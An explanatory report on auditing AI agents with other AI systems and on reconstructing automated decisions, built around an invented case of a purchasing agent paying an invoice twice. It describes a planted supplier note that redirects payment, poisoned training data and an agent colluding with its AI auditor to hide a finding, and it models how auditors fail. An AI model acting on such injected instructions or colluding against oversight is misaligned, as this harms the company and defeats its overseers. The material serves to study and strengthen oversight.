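# Independent Auditing of AI Systems by Other AI Systems, and the Forensic Reconstruction of Automated Decisions

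## What has to be established about an automated decision

An automated decision is a choice that a computer system makes, and often carries out, with little or no human involvement at the time. Lenders' software refuses loans, hospital software moves one patient ahead of another, and company software pays bills. When such a decision goes wrong, an auditor has to find out what it was based on. The auditor may be a person, an organisation or a second AI system, and the system being examined is called the auditee. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an auditing agent for trading firms that works only from records it cannot change.

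The difficulty of an audit depends on the system being audited. The easiest case is a fixed scoring rule that adds points for income, subtracts points for missed payments and leads to refusal below a threshold. Anyone who has the rule and the application form can recalculate the score years later and get the same answer. A statistical model that has learned its weighting from past cases is harder to interpret, though the same inputs will normally produce the same output. The hard case is an agent, a program built around a language model that reads files written in ordinary prose, chooses its own next step and acts through other software.

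According to Ren and colleagues, the older rules for overseeing automated trading relied on three assumptions: the logic was written down, so an examiner could read it; the system's state was the firm's own book, which staff reconciled every day; and an approved version did the same thing on the same inputs until somebody deliberately replaced it. Agents break all three. They supply a free-text rationale instead of written logic, keep memories of their own that shape later actions, and do not reliably make the same decision on the same inputs. The company that hosts the model may also change it without any action by the user.

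### The parts of an agent

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A model version is a particular set of weights, so a provider that swaps in retrained weights has changed the version even if the product keeps its name.

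The prompt is everything the model receives in one call: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any files the software fetched, and the results of earlier steps. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how software uses prompts in a loop. The software assembles the prompt, receives the model's output and checks whether it has the form of an action, such as a tool call. A tool call is a short structured request, for example to pay a certain amount into a certain account, that the software passes to another program. The result goes into the next prompt, and the loop runs until the task ends. The trace is the stored sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results from one run.

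Many models also write a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem before the answer or action, but this text may not give the real reason for the decision. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the files that the open-source assistant OpenClaw leaves on a disk and found that it stores whatever reasoning text the model's provider sends. Some providers send only a summary. Even a full text may leave out what shaped the answer, so Ren and colleagues class an agent's stated reasons as a claim to test.

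### Why the same input can give different outputs

One source of variation is deliberate chance. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting known as the temperature. A low temperature piles nearly all the probability onto the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 to choose. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so a draw of 0.45 falls in the third token's stretch, which runs from 0.30 to 0.60. The draw comes from a deterministic generator. Anyone who has stored the generator's state, and who controls everything else about the run, can get the same token again.

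Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the top-scoring token, but a hosted model's output can still vary between identical runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round the intermediate results of a sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks.

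Other differences come from outside the model. A request that looks the same is actually different if a memory file has grown, a database row has changed, a web service times out, or the provider has updated the model. A changed token may only change a phrase in a chat window, but in an agent, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it can turn a request to look up an order into a request to escalate the case, and every later step follows from that. Gruber and Hilgert observed this in the laboratory, where the same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of periodic tasks.

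A single rerun is weak evidence of what an agent did originally. An agent that misbehaved the first time may behave well on the rerun, and misbehavior on the rerun shows only that the agent is capable of it.

### The twice-paid invoice

The following case is invented, including the company, dates and records. A company uses an AI purchasing agent to pay its suppliers. It runs the agent's software itself and rents the language model from an outside provider.

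- On 3 March the agent pays a supplier's invoice into the account it has always used for that supplier.
- On 10 March the provider replaces the model with a newer version.
- On 12 March a note appears in the supplier's file. It gives new bank details and asks the company to resend anything outstanding.
- On 17 March the agent pays the same invoice again, this time into the account named in the note.

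When the company telephones, the supplier confirms that it received the first payment and has never changed banks. One group inside the company blames the note, which looks like fraud, while the other blames the update, because the agent had never before paid an invoice twice.

### Auditing a system and reconstructing a decision

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. An audit of the purchasing agent would check whether it pays only approved invoices, once each, into verified accounts. A forensic reconstruction concerns a single event, and here would seek to explain why money left the company on 17 March.

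Auditing and forensics are better distinguished by the question each answers than by when each takes place. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places auditing before a system goes into use and forensics after an incident, but audits also happen later. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) includes evaluations of a system's past operation, even those prompted by a specific event. An agent can meet its standard on almost every invoice while the 17 March payment remains unexplained, and the company would learn little about its other payments from a flawless account of that one.

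*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) considers claims of the form "every action in this period met this policy". One authenticated exception is enough to contradict such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every action and that each one met the policy. Reconstructing a second payment of the same invoice could therefore contradict a company's claim that its agent pays each invoice once, but no single reconstruction could establish that claim.

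Three properties of a system matter for both auditing and reconstruction, and a system can have some of them without the others. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and explainability as people's ability to understand how it reaches its decisions. Auditability is the capacity for independent, systematic evaluation, which depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. If the company published the agent's full instructions but kept no traces, the agent would be fairly transparent, but nobody could check what it did on 17 March. A fluent paragraph from the agent about why it paid would look like an explanation, but it would still need to be checked against other evidence. A model whose weights nobody can interpret may be quite auditable if others hold good records of its inputs and outputs.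 How far an auditor can be trusted also depends on its independence from the auditee.

### Five questions

Ren and colleagues propose that records are good enough if a reviewer can use them alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the material the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies in their survey recorded everything a reviewer would need to do this. For the invoice, the investigator has to answer five questions.

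1. **What reached the system?** The investigator needs the prompt as the model received it on 17 March. That the note sat in the supplier's file does not show that the agent's software fetched it.
2. **Which model and configuration ran?** This covers the version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools on offer and settings such as temperature.
3. **What did the system do?** The answer lies in the tool calls with their exact arguments and results, and in records that others keep, such as the bank's.
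4. **What did the decision depend on?** Some input or component made the difference between paying and not paying, and the investigator wants to know which.
5. **Is the record complete and unaltered?** These are two properties, and a record can have one without the other.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The second and third, for example, require different evidence. An agent's configuration shows what it could do, but, as Zhao and colleagues stress, only the record of a run shows what it did. The payment tool may have allowed transfers to any account for months before the agent made a bad transfer.

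Knowing what the agent did does not explain why it did it. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical purchasing runs that both end in approval. In one, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid policy, gets a successful reply from the budget system and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out, and an informal override produces the same approval. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell the runs apart.

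Even with the inputs added, a trace may not show what caused a decision. Suppose it shows the note in the prompt and, a few steps later, the payment. The note may have caused the payment, but the agent may also have already decided to pay again and taken only the account number from the note. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes the general point with two agents, one that reads confidential files and one that sends messages to a trading desk. A log that records only these two actions does not show whether anything in the message came from the files. More entries of the same kind will not show this, nor will proof that nobody has tampered with the log.

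Verifying a log's integrity does not establish that the log is complete. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four from the same account. The signature authenticates the entries in the log but cannot show whether an entry was never written. The fourth email's absence from the log also does not establish who sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

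The fourth answer, in turn, relies on the first, second and fifth, because any test of what the decision depended on has to start from the right prompt and model. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw did not keep the assembled prompt, so an investigator had to approximate it from files that people could have edited in the meantime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model version now available for testing is the one that caused the harm. In the invoice case, the provider may have updated the model again by the time anyone investigates.

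Good answers to all five questions would still not show that the decision was justified. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an action can carry a valid signature from the agent and still break the rules, and Pang and colleagues hold that correctness and fairness each need evidence beyond the reconstructed path. Judging whether the decision was justified also requires a standard. Suppose the company's written policy told the agent to use the most recent bank details in the supplier's file without calling the supplier to confirm them. The choice of account would then have followed policy, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote it. The agent's records may not settle whether anyone intended the loss or who must bear it.

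### The note or the update

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish contextual factors, which are specific to one use (a document with planted instructions, a tool that fails), from system factors, which stay the same across uses (training, the system prompt, the surrounding code). Of the two suspected causes, the note is a contextual factor and the update is a system factor. Investigating the note requires the external text that the model received, while investigating the update requires the provider's change log.

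The note is a more likely cause of the double payment if the trace shows that it was in the prompt before the payment call. The evidence is much stronger if removing only the note stops the double payment, and if the old model version also pays twice when given the same note. The update is a more likely cause if, since 10 March, the agent has also paid twice for suppliers whose files contain no such note. The evidence would be stronger if the new version paid twice without the note and the old version paid only once with it. Because runs vary, each comparison needs many repetitions.

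There are two errors to explain, though, and they may have different causes. The update could account for the agent's failure to notice that it had already paid, but it is hard to see how new weights could have produced that particular account number. The note contains the number but applies only to outstanding invoices, and this one was settled. The second payment may have required both a planted note and a new version of the agent that was more likely to act on it. Ezell and colleagues likewise treat incidents as the product of a chain of causes.

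It may also have happened without either suspected cause. If the payment system wrongly reported the first transfer as failed, the agent may have been right to retry, and the note may have affected only where the money went. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a similar warning in a hypothetical case, in which a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The suspected causes include a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store and a model update. The firm finds that the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the provider eventually links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, which the firm could not inspect.

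## Grading the auditor's independence

The company that paid its supplier twice could assign the investigation to the agent itself, internal auditors, an outside firm, or a second AI system working for any of them. How far to trust the findings depends partly on what the investigator has in common with the agent and with the people who run it.

Professional codes for financial auditing require the auditor to have no interests or relationships that could compromise the audit, and an auditor either meets this requirement or fails it. Company structure adds some protection. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *External Auditor Assessment Tool* (2025), the audit committee of a US public company hires, pays and oversees its external auditor. The fee still comes from the company, but a board committee chooses the auditor instead of leaving the choice to the managers who prepared the accounts.

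IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software and systems, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means the developer does not control the checkers' budget. The standard also recognises looser arrangements, including one in which the developer's own staff do the checking, so it treats independence as a matter of degree.

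An AI auditor can pass the tests about people and money and still be a poor check. It may belong to an outside firm with no stake in the result but run on the same language model as the agent, so a note that misleads one may mislead the other. It may also rely entirely on logs that the audited company could have edited. The IEEE 1012 rule about separate tools partly addresses the first problem, but none of the standard's three requirements for independence addresses the second.

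### Three axes

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. Principal independence concerns who controls, pays and instructs the auditor. Substrate independence concerns which technical parts the auditor and auditee share: model family and version, training data, tools, guardrails (filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs) and hosting. Evidence independence concerns who could have altered or invented the records unnoticed.

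| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses, so later changes show |
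| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component; fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat without the auditee; separate data path | As for 2, with proof of which code produced the records, so records invented beforehand also show |

The proof in the last cell usually comes from attestation, a record signed by the hardware that identifies the code it loaded. An audit's evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the auditor's opinion relies on, so one editable log can lower the grade even if every other record is signed.

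The evidence column fits some records badly. Neither the purchasing company nor its model provider could have altered the bank's record of the 17 March payment, so it should get a good grade by the axis's definition. But under the written procedure, only records with signatures and proofs from a witnessed log get a 2 or 3. Provider logs get a 1, and everything else gets a 0, which, read literally, includes an ordinary bank statement.

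Auditors often cannot find out what a commercial AI system consists of. If the components of either system are undisclosed, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the substrate grade at 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". Disclosure has to cover what the system loaded when it ran. They cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, which its name and version would not have revealed. They expect vendors to contest the cap, and it can be unfair to a particular audit. If the provider will not identify the model it installed on 10 March, an auditor using another vendor's model gets at most a 1, even if the two systems have nothing in common. Without the cap, though, a provider could raise its customers' grades by withholding this information.

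The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor (principal 3) who uses the auditee's own model (substrate 0) to read the agent's own account (evidence 0) gets a 0. The argument for this rule assumes an adversary who wants an undeserved clean report and can attack the audit at its weakest point. An auditor controlled by the adversary will sign a false report. An auditor with the same blind spots as the agent will miss what the agent missed, and an honest, capable auditor will still reach the wrong conclusion from doctored records. Any one of these failures is enough to produce the undeserved report, so a high grade on one axis does not make up for a low grade on another.

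The rule works only if a 2 means roughly the same resistance to attack on every axis. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the rubric does not guarantee this. Splitting one level in two on a single axis would change some overall grades even if the audits stayed the same.

### The seven steps

The grades come out of a procedure that applies to human and AI auditors alike:

1. **Inventory.** List the agent's identity, tools, credentials, memory and the systems it acts on, and do the same for any AI auditor.
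2. **Principal graph.** Use contracts and payment records to map who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party.
3. **Substrate lineage.** Record the models, tools, guardrails and hosting of both systems as they were at run time.
4. **Evidence.** Grade every record on which the opinion will rest and state its scope: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why.
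5. **Probing.** Test the agent with planted attacks and failure scenarios, run from a system at least one substrate grade away.
6. **Determination.** A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion signs it. AI systems may supply hypotheses and evidence but do not issue the opinion.
7. **Report.** Publish the opinion with all three grades and the share of records whose scope is stated. If anyone has measured the auditor's performance, give its detection rate and its false-alarm rate together, since an auditor that flags everything will miss nothing.

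The fourth step is to state the scope, because even a record with a high evidence grade may be incomplete. One verification provider applied the scheme to its own records of 3,413 public addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of the 82, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes.

### Three arrangements for a purchasing agent

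Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the rubric to an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags anything that does not fit. They consider four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging an exception.
- The same invoice arrives again with different bank details.
- An operator rewrites the exception log afterwards.
- The agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

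The first two together come close to the case of the twice-paid invoice.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions. This scores 0 on every axis, and according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it is what most dashboards deliver today. The company that paid twice would be doing much the same if it asked its agent to explain the payment and filed the answer.

A more conventional company has an internal audit team that uses a second agent to check the provider's logs. If the second agent uses the same model family and the same connectors as the first, the grades are 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence. The overall grade is still 0, even if the team is diligent. A note that misled the first agent would tend to mislead the second, and neither agent would find anything if an operator had rewritten the logs.

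In the strongest of the three arrangements, the company hires an outside firm, which repeats the matching with another vendor's model and with a fixed-rule program. The agent runs on attested hardware and signs its tool calls, which go into a witnessed log. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2, which could rise only if someone other than the company appointed and paid the firm. In the invoice case, a program that compares invoice numbers with past payments would have found the duplicate regardless of the note in the supplier's file, because the note's text doesn't affect the comparison.

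### What the model predicts

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often each arrangement would find and report a fault that the agent had already missed. The probability is a product of three terms:

$$\text{detection} = d \times c \times e$$

The first, $d$, is the chance that the auditor reports a fault after finding it. It is set at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for principal grades 0 to 3. The last, $e$, is 1 if the records are good enough to show the fault and 0 otherwise. Showing the hidden instruction or the duplicate invoice requires at least provider logs, while showing the rewritten log or the secret coordination requires tamper-evident records.

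The middle term, $c$, is the chance that the auditor catches what the agent missed, and it depends on the substrate. The method comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup components that fail together. Suppose each system misses a fault with probability $p = 0.10$, and a share $\beta$ of those misses has a common cause that affects both systems. The common cause then strikes with probability $\gamma = \beta p$. When it does not strike, each system misses independently with probability $q$, chosen so that the total comes to $p$. This gives

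$$c = 1 - \frac{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^2}{p}$$

For a same-family auditor, $\beta$ is set at 0.90. Then $\gamma$ is 0.09, $q$ is about 0.011, and about 9.01% of faults get past both systems. Since the agent alone misses 10%, the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent misses. For substrate grades 1 to 3, the values of $\beta$ are 0.70, 0.46 and 0.05, which give catch rates of 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%. The 0.46 is derived from measurements of a panel of AI judges, and the 0.05 from the top of the range expected for diverse electronics in an industrial safety standard.

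This calculation has two exceptions where $c$ is 1, because a fixed-rule program always catches the duplicate invoice and tamper-evident records always expose a rewritten log. The table gives the results, with grades in the order principal, substrate, evidence.

| Arrangement | Grades | Overall | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
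| Agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate substrate, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate substrate, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
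| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
| External firm, separate substrate, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate substrate, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

The internal team with a same-family auditor finds and reports 5.9% of faults in the two classes it can detect, which is 0.6 times 9.9%, and none in the other two. The external, technically separate and attested audit achieves 77.3% in its worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander declared the parameters behind these figures rather than measuring any real agent or audit, and they warn against quoting the figures as expected detection rates.

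In the paper's own checks, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the common-cause share varies from 0.80 to 0.95 and the internal team's reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if only the fixed-rule program gets credit for the top substrate grade and the other vendors' models count as no better than grade 2. The ranking of the eight arrangements stays the same for miss rates between 0.02 and 0.30 at the declared values of $\beta$, but changes once those values move halfway towards their average. The internal team's worst-case 0% follows from the assumption that provider logs cannot reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination, so it does not depend on any of these numbers.

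Adding more auditors of the same family helps little in this model. About 9% of faults escape all of them, however many there are, whereas about 4.9% escape both the agent and a single auditor from another vendor. The 9% limit exists because the model assumes that some faults always escape every same-family auditor. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of auditors cannot establish this. A different model that fits the same kind of data has no such limit.

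In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team on a separate substrate does about six times better in the worst case than an external firm using the auditee's model family (51.6% against 8.9%). They take this as a guide to what a company should buy, but the result needs more caution than they give it. Above grade 0, they let the reporting probability vary only between 0.6 and 1.0, while the catch rate varies between 9.9% and 85.9%, so the substrate was bound to look more important. If an internal team passed on only one in ten of the faults it found, its advantage would disappear. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find for themselves.

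#### When a higher grade means a weaker audit

Across the 64 possible combinations of the three grades, a plain average overstates the assurance in 92.2% of cases, compared with the modelled worst case. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest grade, overstates it in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstates it in only 15.6%, but understates it more often than the weakest-link rule does. Within the model, the case against averaging is therefore strong, but the reason to prefer the lowest grade over other pessimistic rules is mostly that it is easy to read.

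Fixed thresholds on each axis do worse because they don't account for how a surplus on one axis can make up for a deficit on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a provisional minimum of 2 on every axis for high-risk systems, which yields 45.8% in the worst case. The internal team on a separate substrate fails this minimum because of its principal grade, yet it scores 51.6%. For safety-critical systems they suggest minimums of 3, 2 and 3, which yield 50.9%, but an audit graded 2, 3 and 2 would fail despite scoring 77.3%.

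The first of these reversals disappears if the internal team's reporting probability is below about 0.53 instead of 0.6. The general problem remains, because an overall grade of 1 alone covers worst cases from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore call their minimums placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades.

The list of faults matters as much as the thresholds. None of the four faults requires the top evidence grade. If the list also included records that the provider invented before anyone signed them, the worst case would drop to 0% for every arrangement with an evidence grade of 2 or less, including the proposed high-risk minimum.

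### What current rules require

Most of the rules and commitments on AI auditing deal with the principal axis. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is a voluntary agreement that the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

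An auditor that a company hires under the accord would get a principal grade of 2 at most. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two companies could keep the commitment with audits of very different quality, and one of the auditors could be running the auditee's own model.

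Illinois has gone further than the accord by making outside audits a legal duty. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts only on 1 January 2028. The Act applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Because the developer again hires the auditor, the principal grade is 2. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois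 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the comparable frontier AI laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) contain no audit duty.

Other states have started with the auditors' qualifications. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, California enacted two connected measures that year. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law. Standards written under SB 813 could in principle cover shared models and the integrity of logs, which a register alone does not cover.

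New York City's Local Law 144, which is older and narrower, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and has been enforced since July 2023. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Ghanem and Al-Bander classify this as a principal rule only. They classify ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the international standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, the same way. The standard covers impartiality but not substrate or evidence.

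The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, so provider logs with an evidence grade of 1 would be enough. Depending on the system, the Act's conformity assessment relies on either the provider's internal control or a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. On the principal axis, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade internal control as 1 and assessment by a notified body as 3. The 3 looks generous, because the provider may generally choose its notified body and normally pays the fee, an arrangement that the rubric describes as a 2. In June 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

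A voluntary scheme from AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on auditing frontier AI, focuses more on evidence. Its assurance levels run from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels thus mainly concern the auditor's access and the reliability of what the auditor sees. A high level would not rule out an AI auditor from the same model family as the auditee.

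### Who should pay the auditor

Almost every existing or planned arrangement lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Few people defend self-assessment as a substitute for outside audits. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and quotes a commenter who called self-certification a clear conflict of interest. The dispute is about whether an audit paid for by the audited company is much better than self-assessment.

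Supporters of letting AI companies hire their own auditors point to financial auditing, where companies have long paid the firms that examine them. Transparency Coalition argues that these firms risk their reputations whenever they sign off on accounts, and that one fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. A company that hires its own auditor can also give it technical help and early access. The company's internal knowledge is valuable too. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. NTIA adds that companies can become less rigorous in examining themselves when they are under pressure to open up to outsiders.

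Opponents can cite the same example, because Arthur Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts, and its collapse came too late for the people who had relied on them. Pressure to please a client can also weaken an audit without fraud. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests only what falls within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as a verdict on the whole system. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to accept such a scope. The same firm may also have helped to design the controls it is assessing.

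The best evidence on the question comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a field experiment on the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their environmental auditors. They compared it with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not isolate the effect of who pays, and deceiving the public may be harder or easier about AI companies than about factories. Still, the results make the 0.9 that Ghanem and Al-Bander assign to company-paid auditors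 look optimistic. In their model, replacing such an auditor with a regulator's appointee adds only 8.6 percentage points to the worst case, because they set the value for company-paid auditors so high.

Under some reforms, the company still pays the auditor but has less influence over it. A board committee can hire the auditor, as in financial auditing. Desai proposes that assessors disclose commercial relationships before starting and submit to independent quality review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The rubric has no obvious place for such a team, which is in the same organisation as the developers but has a separate reporting line.

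Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that auditors with a principal grade of 3 barely exist for AI agents. An insurer is one of the few parties that might appoint one for a loss as ordinary as the twice-paid invoice, since it has to decide whether to pay the claim and can make access to the records a condition of cover. But an insurer has interests too, and would save money by blaming the update if the company's policy covered fraud by outsiders and excluded software errors.

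## Measuring how well an AI auditor finds faults

An AI auditor can be fully independent of an agent and still be bad at finding the agent's mistakes. The direct way to check is to test it on cases with known answers. A tester takes traces of ordinary runs, plants errors, called seeded faults, in some of them, and records where each one is. The auditor then gets the whole set without being told which traces are faulty or how many there are. To test an auditor for the purchasing agent, the company could take traces of correct payments and alter some to show the agent paying a settled invoice again or following a supplier's note with false bank details.

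The miss rate is the share of seeded faults that the auditor fails to report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean traces that it flags. An auditor can get a miss rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing, so a test has to report both. Even a combined score can make a useless auditor look good. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could spot permissions that an agent did not need. It used F1, which averages the share of real faults found and the share of flags that are correct, penalising a low value of either. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, and the best auditor, a language model, scored only 0.695.

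### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the auditor finds all 100 of 100 seeded faults. If it misses each fault independently with probability $m$, the chance of such a run is $(1-m)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $m$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. A single miss would raise that bound to about 4.7%. For larger tests with no misses, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of faults. The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and resemble the ones the auditor will meet in use. Testing a hundred faults made by putting different invoice numbers into one template is closer to testing one fault a hundred times.

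False alarms matter more than they seem to, because real faults are rare. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 10,000 payments a year, of which 10 are wrong, and the auditor misses 3% of the wrong ones. It then raises about 9.7 correct flags a year. If $\pi$ is the share of payments that are wrong and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + (1-m)\pi}$$

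| False-alarm rate | False flags a year | Share of flags that are false | Clean traces needed to show it, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 98% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 91% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 51% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9% | about 30,000 |

If an auditor correctly passes 99% of clean payments, nine out of ten of its flags would still be wrong. The last column, which uses the same 95% bound as before, shows that a useful test needs far more clean traces than faulty ones. Clean traces are easy to get from ordinary payments, but 3,000 payments picked at random would contain about three real errors, so someone has to check each apparent false alarm before counting it against the auditor.

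### Planting faults fairly

Planted faults can be too easy to find for reasons unrelated to auditing. Zhao and colleagues require that a planted fault match a documented kind of failure, that no trivial method can detect it, and that faulty and clean runs look alike in other respects. The label must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of their own two sets of planted faults met all five conditions, so they gave neither any weight as evidence. In one set, the editing left an inconsistency that a simple check found every time. Similarly, in one of the six sources of their permissions data, the permission an agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that looked only at position found all 510 unneeded permissions without an error.

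A control run without the evidence can show whether an auditor uses it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests auditors of AI-written research reports on 50 claims from each report, some of which Claude models have corrupted. The auditors run on GPT-5.6, which comes from a different vendor than Claude, and receive the claims along with the records of the research. In the control run, they receive only the claims. An auditor that scores equally well without the records is picking out claims that sound wrong, and would probably miss a false claim that sounded right.

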